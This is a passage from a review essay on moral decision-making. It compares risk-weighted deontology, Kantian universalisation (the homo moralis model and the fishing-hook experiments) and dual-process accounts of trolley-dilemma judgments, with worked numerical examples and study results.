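
Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If the weight against an act that certainly breaks a rule is W, the weight against an act with probability p of breaking it is p × W. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as much as 100 deaths, and a guilty skier's death doesn't count. Shooting one skier with a 4% chance of being innocent saves ten people and scores 10 − 4, or 6. Shooting both scores 12, so the two shots are permissible together as well as separately. If the chance of innocence is 15%, each shot scores −5,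 so you should shoot neither skier.

Weighting the rules doesn't remove every puzzle of this kind. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) argues that even moderate rules lead to cases in which each of two acts is wrong but doing both is permissible. Suppose one switch spares Ann 10 units of pain and gives Ben 8, while another spares Ben 10 and gives Ann 8. Using either switch alone harms one person for a slightly larger benefit to the other, which deontologists generally forbid. Using both leaves each of them 2 units better off.

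Lazar builds a deontological decision theory out of such weights. He keeps standard decision theory's assumptions that an agent can compare the reasons for and against an act and that a reason counts in proportion to its probability. He defends the first by considering a bomb that would save a national park but might kill someone. If natural beauty and an innocent life could not be compared, even a tiny chance of killing someone would leave you unable to say whether to set off the bomb. Nearly every choice carries some such chance, so you could hardly ever decide anything.

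Lazar's argument for the second idea also counts against ignoring small risks. Suppose a firefighter is planning a controlled burn and ignores any possibility with a probability below 1%. A 3% chance that the weather will turn is too large to ignore. But if she divided it into five different changes of wind, each with a probability of 0.6%, she could ignore them all, so her decision would depend on how she described the weather.

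The duties count as agent-relative reasons, so you shouldn't kill one person to prevent five murders. A duty's weight can also depend on what you know. Lazar thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does a greater wrong the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, because taking the larger risk shows more disrespect. He doesn't list the weights, and regards working them out as the task of moral philosophy in general.

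He departs from standard decision theory at the last step, which is to choose the option with the highest expected score. He uses three trolley cases to explain why. In the first, you may divert a trolley from ten people to a side track where it will kill two. In the second, one trolley is heading for ten strangers and another for your son. You can stop only one, and you may save your son. In the third, you can save your son only by diverting the trolley towards two people, which is not permitted.

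If all these reasons lay on one scale, the reason to save ten people would outweigh the reason not to kill two, and the reason to save your son would outweigh the reason to save ten. The reason to save him would then also outweigh the reason not to kill two, which contradicts the third verdict. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength, one for justifying acts and one for requiring them. The reason to save ten people is strong enough to justify killing two but not to require you to let your son die, whereas the duty not to kill two people is strong enough to require that.

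He proposes that an act is permissible if no alternative is better in expectation, or if every better alternative either would require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits her. Suppose you have the last ticket to a play, and a stranger would enjoy it slightly more than you. Giving the ticket away is better, but you may keep it. So this agent ranks all her options, with duties included in the ranking, instead of ruling some out before she compares results. She may then choose an option that isn't ranked highest.

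Tarsney objects that a theory with finite weights gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying a duty's weight by its probability and develops an alternative. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to solve the puzzles by distinguishing two ways of understanding risk. Lazar says his own theory has trouble with the view that no number of headaches could outweigh one life. If the person whose life is at stake might survive untreated, the headaches count in the cases where he does, and enough of them could outweigh the chance of saving him. Lazar also leaves open how to judge a series of risky acts when each looks acceptable alone but the series doesn't.

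Lazar's theory is incomplete as a theory of behaviour, because knowing what Ruth may do doesn't tell us what she will do. But his three cases would make a good experiment. Someone who diverted the trolley in the first, saved her son in the second and let him die in the third could not be maximising a single score that gives each life a fixed value and killing a fixed penalty.

### Telling the two agents apart

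Researchers can't always tell from simple choices between keeping and breaking a rule whether an agent treats the rule as a constraint or counts duty as one term in a single score. As in Ruth's case, they can raise the friend's benefit. This changes the point at which an agent with a duty term switches between keeping and breaking the rule, but has no effect on the switching point of an agent whose rule lapses at a fixed threshold.

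A dilemma could also offer more than one way to break the rule. Suppose one agent follows a rule against lying that lapses when enough is at stake, after which she saves as much as she can. Another agent subtracts 30 units for each lie. Telling one lie would save 1,000 units and telling three would save 1,010, and both figures are past the point where the first agent's rule lapses. She tells three lies. The second agent scores the options at 970 and 920, and tells one.

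Choices involving risk should distinguish a cut-off from a weight more sharply. An agent with a 5% cut-off will accept a 4% chance of killing an innocent person for a fairly small benefit, but will refuse a 6% chance however large the benefit. If she instead gives the killing a weight of 100 deaths, she will accept the 4% risk to save more than four people and the 6% risk to save more than six. Researchers could ask people how many lives an act would have to save to justify each level of risk. With a weight, that number would rise smoothly with the risk, whereas above a cut-off no number would be enough.

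These agents also need different information. If an experiment hid the payoffs behind buttons, someone with an absolute constraint wouldn't press the button for a forbidden option, because its payoffs wouldn't affect her choice. An agent with a threshold would need to know only whether the stakes were high enough to matter. An agent who adds everything into one score would want the exact figure.

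## Do people choose by asking what would happen if everyone did the same?

A duty bonus and a constraint both describe how a rule affects someone's choice, but neither explains why she has that rule and not another. Universalisation is a way of working out rules from results. Suppose John could catch more fish with a new kind of hook, and the lake can stand a few such hooks but not twenty. John still doesn't use one, because the fish would die out if everyone did. Like an outcome-based chooser, he calculates results, but they are the results of everyone using the hook, which may never happen. He then follows this rule, although breaking it would have better results in his own case.

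### Kant's question in economics

Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. He was not asking which principle has the best results. In his view, a false promise fails the test because if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, and the liar could no longer get what he wanted by making one.

Economists turned this into a question about payoffs. In 1975 Jean-Jacques Laffont tried to explain why people don't leave their beer cans on the beach. He assumed that a typical person supposes everyone else will act as she does, and then chooses what is best for her. In 2010 John Roemer defined a "Kantian equilibrium" as a situation in which nobody would want everyone to increase or decrease what they are doing by the same proportion.

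Suppose two people fish in a lake, and each hour of fishing brings in 12 fish minus one for every hour that the two of them fish in total. If each thinks only of her own catch, they both fish for four hours and catch 16 each. Neither can do better by changing her hours alone. But if both fished for three hours, they would catch 18 each. Three hours each is a Kantian equilibrium, because neither would catch more if both changed their hours by the same percentage. Either of them could catch 20 by fishing for a fourth hour while the other stopped at three, but Roemer's fishers only consider changes that both of them make. Because the test uses percentages, it also works for people who do different amounts. If one fishes for four hours and the other for two, neither would want both to change by the same percentage.

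### A weight on morality

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2013, put the universalised result and the actual one into a single score. If x is a person's own act and y is the other person's, she chooses the x with the highest value of

(1 − k) · payoff(x, y) + k · payoff(x, x).

In Alger and Weibull's model, a person weighs the payoff she will actually get against the payoff she would get if the other person did the same as her. The weight on the second payoff, k, is between 0 and 1 and measures her degree of morality. If k is 0, she is the selfish agent of economics textbooks, and if k is 1, she always does what would give her the highest payoff if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull call all these agents *homo moralis*.

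Both payoffs are her own, so her concern is not altruism. She also doesn't believe that the other person will copy her. Some people do believe that their choice influences the other person's, which psychologists call magical thinking. They would make similar choices, but because of a factual mistake.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player always defects, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. *Homo moralis* scores her options like this:

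| | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k |
| Defecting | 5(1 − k) + 1k = 5 − 4k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 |

She cooperates with a cooperator if k is more than 1/2, and with a defector if k is more than 1/3. The threshold is lower with a defector because defecting gains her only 1 unit there instead of 2, while the universalised comparison (3 against 1) is the same in both cases. With a k of 0.4, she would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the reverse of what most people do.

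This oddity arises partly because she cannot randomise and does not know the other player's move. If she moves second, she can universalise a policy such as "cooperate if the other player did". Alger and Weibull also let players randomise. With these payoffs, two players with the same k never cooperate if k is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if k is 2/3 or more. In between, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is about 0.43 when k is 0.4.

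### Why such a weight might evolve

Alger and Weibull arrived at this formula by asking which preferences would survive if people with higher payoffs spread at the expense of people with lower ones, rather than choosing it because it resembled Kant.

Suppose almost everyone defects in the dilemma above and gets 1, but a few newcomers cooperate. If people met at random, the newcomers would almost always meet defectors and get 0. But suppose newcomers meet one another 40% of the time, perhaps because they grew up in the same families or villages. They then get 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 on average, so cooperation spreads. It spreads if r, the chance that a newcomer meets another newcomer, is more than 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators gets 5 − 4r on average, which is less than the cooperators' 3 only if r is more than 1/2.

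These are the same two thresholds as before, because the calculation is the same. A rare newcomer who does x in a population that does y gets, on average,

(1 − r) · payoff(x, y) + r · payoff(x, x),

which is the score of *homo moralis* with k equal to r. If the established population has that k, its members already do what would pay a newcomer best, so newcomers can match them but not beat them. Hence Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the rate at which similar types meet. For full siblings who each copy one parent at random, r is 1/2, because the sibling of someone with a rare trait has an even chance of sharing it. Selfish people generally lose out whenever r is above zero and one person's payoff depends on what the other does.

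The proof assumes that people from a large population meet in pairs, that both face the same options and payoffs, and that something outside the model determines who meets whom. It also assumes that nobody can see anyone else's preferences. This matters because if others knew that someone rejected unfair offers, they would make her better ones, and her dislike of unfairness could spread for that reason. Finally, the proof compares *homo moralis* only with types who would act differently, and it assumes that *homo moralis* has a single best act.

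A later model by Alger, Weibull and Laurent Lehmann covers small sums of money like those in experiments. It predicts a mixture of self-interest, the Kantian concern and an altruistic or spiteful attitude towards other people's payoffs. The theory therefore gives researchers a reason to look for k in people's choices, but they can't use it to predict how large k should be because nobody has measured r for our ancestors.

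### Eighteen games with random roles

An altruist and *homo moralis* often do the same thing, which makes k hard to measure. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people in Tilburg play 18 games for money. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player saw the first player's move. Six were trust games, in which the first player can invest money with the second, who then shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. Six were ultimatum games, in which the first player proposes an equal or an unequal split, and the second can reject the unequal one at a cost to both.

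Participants chose what they would do in each role and estimated what others would do. They knew they were equally likely to move first or second. Without this, they could hardly ask what would happen if their partner did the same, because a second mover can't do what a first mover does. When either person could have either role, a participant can imagine both of them following her plan for both roles.

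In one trust game, both players get 30 if the first doesn't invest. If she invests and the second player keeps the money, she gets 10 and he gets 90. If he shares it, they both get R, which is 50 in one version and 70 in another. If the first player expects her partner to keep the money and cares only about how much each of them ends up with, R won't affect whether she invests, because she doesn't expect either of them to get it. This is true whether she is selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality.

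Now suppose she has a k of 0.25 and would share the money herself. She moves first half the time, so investing costs her 10 on average, which counts for 7.5 when weighted by 0.75. If both players followed her plan of investing and sharing, she would get R instead of 30, and she weights this gain by 0.25. When R is 50, the gain of 20 counts for 5, so she doesn't invest. When R is 70, the gain of 40 counts for 10, so she invests, even though she doesn't expect both players to follow her plan.

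Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated three weights for each person: a dislike of getting less than the other player, a dislike of getting more, and k. They set aside 24 people whose estimates were implausibly large. For the other 112, the median estimate of k was 0.10, and most were above zero.

A k of 0.10 rarely changes what someone does. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, both players get 75 if they cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 80 and leaves the other with 20. Suppose a participant would cooperate if she moved first and expects her partner to do so too. Defecting as second mover would gain her 5 half the time, which comes to 2.25 after weighting by 0.9. But if both players did that, they would average 50 instead of 75, and that loss comes to 2.5 after weighting by 0.10, so she narrowly prefers to cooperate. In another version, both players get 55 if they cooperate,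 and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. The weighted gain from defecting is then 15.75 and the weighted universalised loss only 0.5, so she defects. Half the participants cooperated as second movers in the first version and 20% in the second. An altruist would also be more willing to cooperate in the first, so these percentages alone don't show that anyone was universalising.

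The model predicts people's choices better when it includes k. Adding k improved the predictions about as much as adding reciprocity, a tendency to treat people according to how they have behaved, and adding both improved them about twice as much. The estimates of k hardly changed when van Leeuwen and Alger added reciprocity. They roughly doubled, to about 0.2, when the model assumed that people dislike risk, and that version fitted the choices better. So k seems to be more than zero, but its estimated size depends on what else the model assumes.

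Assigning roles at random doesn't completely separate the two motives. *Universalization and altruism* proves that when roles are random, if a pattern of play in which nobody randomises is stable among people like *homo moralis*, it is also stable among altruists, but not the reverse. Researchers who saw only a group's settled habits could therefore not rule out altruism. Van Leeuwen and Alger can distinguish the motives because they have each person's plans for both roles, her expectations, and her choices in games with different payoffs.

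### Selling a lemon behind a veil of ignorance

Outside the laboratory, people usually know their roles, as the seller of a defective car does. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, tested whether people act more morally when reminded that the roles could have been reversed. In Toulouse, 453 participants each made 40 choices about whether to take a gain G that would cause another participant a loss L. In some rounds they learned only that they were the one choosing, and in others that they had an equal chance of being either person. Some rounds also described the choice as selling a defective good to a buyer.

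Suppose a person can take money that gives her a gain of G and makes the other person lose L. If she knows her role, she takes it when G is at least b(G + L), where b measures her dislike of being ahead. Behind the veil of ignorance, she also considers that she would lose L as the buyer if everyone sold. She gives this loss a weight of k, so she takes the money only if G − kL is at least b(G + L). The estimates for the neutral wording were 0.20 for b and 0.22 for k. If she can gain 50 and the other person would lose 140, b(G + L) is 0.20 × 190, or 38. She takes the money if she knows that she is the one choosing, because 50 is more than 38. Behind the veil, G − kL is only about 19, so she refuses.

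With neutral wording, participants who knew their role took the money in 44% of choices. The same people took it 15 percentage points less often behind the veil. Comparing different people showed a drop of only 7 points, which was barely significant. With the market wording, participants who knew their role took the money in 58% of choices, and the veil lowered this by about 19 points in both comparisons.

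The wording seems to have changed the weight people put on being ahead, which was 0.11 in the market version, but not k, which was 0.20. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, had reported from the same experiment that both weights differed between the two wordings, so whether k appears stable depends somewhat on how one analyses the data.

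Both experiments also grouped the participants into types.

| Experiment | Type | Share of people | Dislike of being ahead | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eighteen games | First | 62% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Eighteen games | Second | 38% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Lemon, neutral wording | First | 55% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Lemon, neutral wording | Second | 45% | About zero | 0.34 |
| Lemon, market wording | First | 56% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
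| Lemon, market wording | Second | 44% | About zero | 0.33 |

The types in the games also disliked being behind, with weights of 0.12 and 0.18. No type in either experiment was purely selfish. In the lemon experiment, people who cared less about being ahead had a higher k. These estimates leave out the roughly one in ten participants who made the same choices in both rounds.

The lemon experiment is weaker evidence of universalising than the 18 games. A participant in the buyer's role would lose exactly what the actual buyer loses, so the veil would have the same effect if it only made people think harder about the other person. A fixed duty could also explain the veil's effect. When people knew their role, their choice was certain to take effect, but behind the veil it took effect only half the time. As with Chen and Schonger's sealed envelopes, following a duty not to hurt the buyer would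 then cost less on average. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe discuss this explanation among others. Their estimate of k assumes that people don't universalise at all when they know their role. If some do, the true k is higher, but if the veil works for another reason, the true k is lower.

### The new fishing hook

In these games people had money at stake, and researchers inferred their reasoning from their choices. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, instead asked people to judge someone else's act in cases where universalising gives a different answer from the other ways of judging.

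In a threshold problem, a few people can do something without harming anyone, but if more than a certain number do it, everyone suffers. For example, one more fishing hook may do no harm, and one person can stay home from voting without changing the result. Robbery is different because every robbery does harm, so nobody has to imagine everyone doing it to see what is wrong with it.

In the first study, participants read about various wrongs and said which explanations they found convincing. For threshold problems, they accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, compared with 32% for unfairness and 20% for harm. For wrongs such as hitting someone, they accepted harm as the explanation in 90% of responses.

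In the second study, participants judged whether John could use a new fishing hook. Twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. If fewer than three use the hook, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. In one version, nobody else wants to use the hook. In the other, everyone wants to but has decided not to out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, and no rule forbids it. 76% of participants said John could use the hook when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was. Similar stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

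Someone who considers only the actual results should approve in both versions, since one hook never does any harm. But participants might have disapproved because they took the others' restraint as a sign that using the hook was wrong. So Levine and colleagues ran another version in which the others would like the hook but stay loyal to traditional fishing and know nothing about the danger to the fish. In this version, 51% approved of John using the hook when there was a threshold, compared with 93% when any number of hooks was safe. The others behaved the same way in both cases, so their example can't explain the difference.

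Unfairness could still explain some of it. If there is a threshold, John can use his hook safely only because the others don't use theirs, so he profits from their restraint, whatever their reasons for it. In the version where they held back to protect the fish, 56% of participants in a separate group accepted unfairness as an explanation, and 86% accepted the appeal to what would happen if everyone did it. The two ideas are close, because profiting from other people's restraint means doing something that works only if most people don't do it.

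### A formula for the judgments

Levine and colleagues imagine that participants compare two hypothetical worlds. Let U(n) be the total benefit if n people use the hook, and let n be the number who would use it if they felt free to. The probability that a participant finds the act acceptable is

1 / (1 + e^(t[U(0) − U(n)] + c)),

where t measures how strongly results affect her judgment and c measures how strict she is when the two worlds are equally good. Suppose t is 0.3 and c is −1. If everyone's using the hook would be no worse than nobody's using it, she approves with a probability of 73%. If it would be worse by 10 units, the probability falls to 12%.

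To test this, 350 people judged six versions of the story, with between 0 and 19 other people interested in the hook. Half the participants read that the damage began above four hooks and the fish died out at seven, and for the rest these numbers were ten and thirteen. Fifty-five percent of participants always approved of John using the hook and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell fastest around the threshold they had read about. The formula fitted their answers with the same t and c for both thresholds.

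So roughly a quarter of the participants visibly reasoned this way. The earlier comparisons imply larger shares, since approval differed by 32 percentage points in one and 42 in the other. The lower figure may be partly due to people repeating their first answer when they saw the same story six times. But Levine and colleagues left out everyone who failed questions about the story, including whether others would copy John. This excluded half of the people in the study with six versions and about 40% in the earlier ones, so the shares describe only people who understood and accepted an unusual set of facts.

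The last study tested children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The story has two versions: either he is the only child who wants one, or all the children do but have decided to leave the path intact. Children were more likely to say that taking a stone was okay when only Jimmy wanted one, but the effect was small. Of 180 children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 approved only when nobody else was interested, and 11 did the opposite. The researchers found no change with age, whereas the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that reasoning about what would happen if everyone did the same appears only in adults, and usually only after they have studied philosophy.

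These studies also suggest how researchers could distinguish a universaliser from someone with a duty bonus or a constraint. If Ruth universalises, she should be more willing to break her promise for the food bank when she learns that hardly anyone else would want to break theirs for such a reason. A bonus of 50 points, or a threshold of 100, would stay the same however many people were tempted.

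### Whose results count?

Philosophers in Kant's tradition often say that an act is wrong if everyone doing it would defeat its purpose. John wants more fish, and if everyone used the hook, he would get fewer. To test whether people reason like this, Levine and colleagues changed the story so that John runs a tour boat and can raise his profits with a new motor oil. If the fishermen all used the oil too, the fish would die out, but his tours would do as well as before.

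Participants judged John much as they had judged the fisherman. When the fishermen had no interest in the oil, 71% approved of his using it, and when they all wanted it, 42% did. In a separate group, 90% said that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. So most of the people who disapproved must have been thinking of the fishermen. Levine and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been imagining what everyone involved would agree to.

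This result also counts against Alger and Weibull's formula as a description of these judgments. The tour-boat owner's own payoff is just as high if everyone uses the oil, so *homo moralis* would use it whatever the value of k. She would hesitate only if she imagined that she might have been one of the fishermen, as participants in Toulouse did behind the veil. The formula may still describe how people treat their own money. Nobody in the fishing studies had to give anything up, and it is easier to disapprove of John for using the hook than to decide not to use it oneself.

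### Everybody named John

Whether an act passes the test depends on how we describe it. Levine and colleagues point out that John's act could fall under a rule that lets anyone use the hook, or one that covers only that day, or only people called John. If only people called John used the hook, the fish would be fine.

Nobody would take that rule seriously, but other narrow descriptions are more reasonable. John could say he is using the hook because he knows nobody else will. If everyone felt free to use the hook when nobody else was going to, there would never be more than a few hooks in the lake. Described like this, his act passes the test in every version of the story, and universalising gives the same answer as looking at the actual results. This happens more often as we add facts about the situation to the description.

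Descriptions can also be too broad. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but it isn't wrong to be a dentist. Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act, since most people don't want to be dentists. This doesn't help with the narrow descriptions, because John's neighbours would happily use the hook on the terms he proposes.

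Universalisation can't serve as a standard of rightness without some further reason to prefer one description of an act to another. Psychologists also need to know which description people actually use, because it affects estimates of how many people universalise. Some of the 55% who always approved of John's hook may have been universalising "use it if nobody else will", in which case more people universalise than the study suggests. In experimental games, the researchers fix the description by listing the options, but in Toulouse, people still behaved differently after a reminder that the roles could have been reversed. A study that gave some participants John's own description of his act and others the broad one would show how much the wording matters.

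### What universalising permits

Even with the description settled, universalising doesn't produce Kant's rules. In the trolley problem, pushing the large man kills him but saves five workers. If six people don't know which of the six they will be, each has a one-in-six chance of dying if everyone in the bystander's position pushes, and a five-in-six chance if nobody does. Pushing therefore has the higher payoff when everyone does the same, so behind the veil *homo moralis* with a k of 1 prefers pushing. Kant also held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, which rules out the push. Most people condemn it too, so universalising payoffs doesn't explain their judgment.

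Alger and Weibull describe their second term as Kant's principle applied to the goal of raising everyone's payoff. That goal comes from their theory of evolution, not from Kant. It also would not support Kant's ban on lying to a murderer, since a general practice of lying to murderers would have excellent results as long as murderers still believed what people told them.

Universalising also gives odd reasons for some of the things it does forbid. Levine and colleagues note that "what if everybody did that?" poorly explains why it is wrong to punch someone or betray a friend. Injuring the victim is enough to make a punch wrong, even if nobody else ever punches anyone. Participants in their first study mostly agreed, preferring to explain such wrongs by harm or unfairness. Levine and colleagues therefore treat universalisation as one of several ways people make moral judgments, and leave open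 how people choose between the ways they know.

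## Do rules and calculation come from two separate mental processes?

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that rule-based and outcome-based moral judgments come from different kinds of thinking. In his dual-process theory, a quick emotional reaction against harming people supports rule-based judgments, such as refusing to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others. Slower deliberation about harms and benefits supports outcome-based judgments, such as deciding that five lives outweigh one. If he is right, a theory that gives each person a single score might predict people's choices and still be wrong about how they make them.

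### Greene's early evidence

In studies published in 2001 and 2004, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged sacrificial dilemmas. According to *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026), Greene's team linked outcome-based answers to activity in regions that support cognitive control, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and rule-based answers to activity in regions involved in emotion, such as the amygdala. Greene concluded that deontological philosophy is largely an after-the-fact justification for an ancient alarm reaction to direct personal harm. Pushing a man sets off this alarm and pulling a lever mostly doesn't, which would explain why people judge the two trolley cases differently.

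Other findings fitted the theory. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who show little guilt or empathy, accept sacrificing one person to save several more often than other people do. In 2008, Greene's group found that a distracting task slowed people's outcome-based judgments but not their rule-based ones, as expected if only outcome-based judgments need concentration.

In this theory, the two tendencies can vary separately. A person can be good at weighing consequences and also hate hurting people, so a sacrificial dilemma leaves her torn. Someone else may accept the sacrifice without weighing anything, because harm doesn't bother him.

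### Hurrying and distracting people

If outcome-based answers need deliberation, people should give fewer of them when they have less chance to deliberate. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found in 2011 that people with eight seconds to answer gave more rule-based answers than people who had to wait three minutes. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found the same effect of time pressure when killing one person would save five, but not when it would save five hundred. Capraro reviewed experiments of this kind in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) and concluded that they consistently associate intuition with rule-based judgments.

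Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, found more mixed evidence in much the same literature, listing 12 studies that found the predicted pattern and ten that didn't. The ten include Greene's own distraction experiment, presumably because the distraction changed how fast people answered but not what they answered.

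Researchers have since pooled the experiments. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from about 14,000 participants. The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant, even for dilemmas about harming someone up close, which the theory should fit best. *Intuitive deontology* (2025), by Alina Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, combined 731 effects from 139 studies and found a small but significant overall effect. Capraro also turned the earlier review into a meta-analysis, which suggests that intuition favours habits of self-preservation, including a reluctance to harm others. So thinking less probably pushes people slightly towards rule-based answers.

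The methods may hide a larger effect. People under time pressure can start deliberating while they read the instructions, and eight or ten seconds is much longer than a first reaction takes. Some participants also miss the deadline. Researchers must either exclude them, which removes the slowest thinkers from the hurried group, or keep people in that group who weren't hurried.

Response times are hard to interpret because people often decide slowly when the options seem about equally good. If someone refuses nine sacrifices out of ten, she was probably nearly undecided about the one she accepts, so her outcome-based answer will be slow. For someone who accepts nine out of ten, the slow answer will be the rule-based one. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay reanalysed the response-time studies in 2017, allowing for how often each person gave outcome-based answers and how often each dilemma drew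 rule-based ones. They found no remaining relation between speed and the kind of answer.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to respond to moral dilemmas at once and then again after thinking. About 70% of the people who gave an outcome-based answer after reflection had also given it at first. People who changed their minds moved towards the outcome-based answer only slightly more often than away from it. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that, in one study, thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

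### Do rule-followers notice what they are giving up?

A person who refuses to sacrifice anyone may never have considered the lives she could save, or she may have considered them and still refused. In a serial version of the dual-process theory, the emotional reaction comes first and deliberation is optional, so people who stop at the reaction shouldn't feel any conflict. In a parallel version, both processes start together, so everyone should feel some conflict. In a hybrid version, people grasp both the wrongness of the harm and the number of lives intuitively, before any deliberation.

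In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) compared ordinary dilemmas with reversed ones, in which participants chose whether to kill five people to save one. In a reversed dilemma, refusing both follows the rule against killing and saves more lives. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. Half of them also had to remember a complicated pattern of dots while they decided, which uses up working memory needed for deliberation. The others remembered an easy pattern.

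People were about 0.66 points less confident in refusing the ordinary sacrifice than in refusing the reversed one. So they seemed to notice the five lives, which counts against the serial version. The complicated pattern didn't reduce this loss of confidence, although it should have if people needed to deliberate to see what was at stake. Białek and De Neys conclude that the hybrid version is right and that people have an outcome-based intuition as well as a rule-based one.

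This analysis included only 48 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the dots. But a repetition with 64 such people gave nearly the same drop, 0.64 points, again regardless of the pattern. The two studies also differed in the question they asked. When Białek and De Neys asked "Would you pull the lever?", the complicated pattern made people less willing to sacrifice someone, as Greene's theory predicts, but it had no such effect when they asked whether pulling the lever was morally acceptable. Deliberation may therefore matter more for deciding to do something unpleasant than for judging it right.

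### Measuring the two tendencies separately

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't show why someone accepts the harm. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this by adapting a method called process dissociation, in which they paired each dilemma with a version where the harm would do no net good. In Capraro's example, a person is tortured to stop a pipe bomb from exploding in one version and to stop a bomb full of paint in the other.

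The method assumes that a concern for outcomes determines the answer with probability U. If it doesn't, a rule against harm determines the answer with probability D, and if neither does, the participant accepts the harm. She refuses the pointless harm with probability U + (1 − U)D, because either the concern for outcomes or the rule leads her to refuse it. She refuses the useful harm with probability (1 − U)D, because only the rule leads her to refuse it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives U. If she refuses 80% of pointless harms and 40% of useful ones, U is 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4, and D is 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

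| Participant | Refuses pointless harm | Refuses useful harm | U (outcomes) | D (rule) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Paul | 40% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Lena | 100% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All three accept 60% of the useful harms, so they would look equally utilitarian in a study with only ordinary dilemmas. But Paul accepts harms that achieve nothing just as often, while Lena refuses all of them.

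Patil and colleagues ran eight studies with a total of 4,204 participants and used this method in several of them. They measured people's reasoning ability and how much they enjoy reasoning, using questionnaires, tests and brain anatomy. People who reasoned better and enjoyed it more scored higher on U, but their D scores were no different. This answers one objection to Greene's theory, that good reasoners might accept sacrifices only because harm upsets them less. If that were true, their D scores should have been lower.

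These are differences between people, and they don't show that reasoning in the moment changes anyone's answer. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U and left D unchanged. But when Rehren pooled 12 results of this kind, from 2,577 people, the effect was not significant. A possible explanation for all these findings is that people who enjoy reasoning worked out their moral views long ago and now reach outcome-based answers quickly. The 70% who gave their considered answer straight away would fit this explanation.

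The arithmetic of process dissociation doesn't show that there are two processes. Suppose Maria has only one process, which produces a single score with some random error. She accepts a harm with probability 1/(1 + e^(k − b)), where b is the benefit and k is a penalty for causing harm. If k is 1.39, she accepts a pointless harm (b = 0) 20% of the time and a useful one (b = 1.79) 60% of the time, as in the table. The method still assigns her a U of 0.40 and a D of 0.67.

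If her penalty rises by 1 and her concern for benefits stays the same, she refuses 91.6% of pointless harms and 64.4% of useful ones. Her D rises to 0.88, as it should, but her U drops to 0.27, as if she also cared less about outcomes. Researchers can use U and D to compare people, but a change in either doesn't prove that a separate mental process has changed.

### The CNI model

In a standard dilemma, following the rule always means doing nothing, so someone who dislikes getting involved will look like a principled rule-follower. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model to separate the two. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

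To do this, the researchers added cases in which the norm calls for action. In one version, a doctor decides whether to use a treatment that will kill a patient, which the norm forbids. In another, a colleague is about to use it and the doctor decides whether to intervene, which the norm requires. Each version comes in two forms, depending on whether acting would do more good than harm.

According to the model, a participant follows the consequences with probability C. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability N. If she does neither, she does nothing with probability I and acts otherwise. If C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6, she acts at these rates:

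| The norm | Effect of acting | What consequences favour | What the norm favours | Chance that she acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbids acting | More good than harm | Acting | Not acting | 44% |
| Forbids acting | More harm than good | Not acting | Not acting | 14% |
| Requires acting | More good than harm | Acting | Acting | 79% |
| Requires acting | More harm than good | Not acting | Acting | 49% |

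The CNI model can change how a study's results are interpreted. People with stronger psychopathic traits choose the "utilitarian" option more often in standard dilemmas, but in studies using the model they tend to respond less to both norms and consequences. This makes them more like Paul than like a utilitarian. Whether answers to such dilemmas predict other moral conduct is a separate question.

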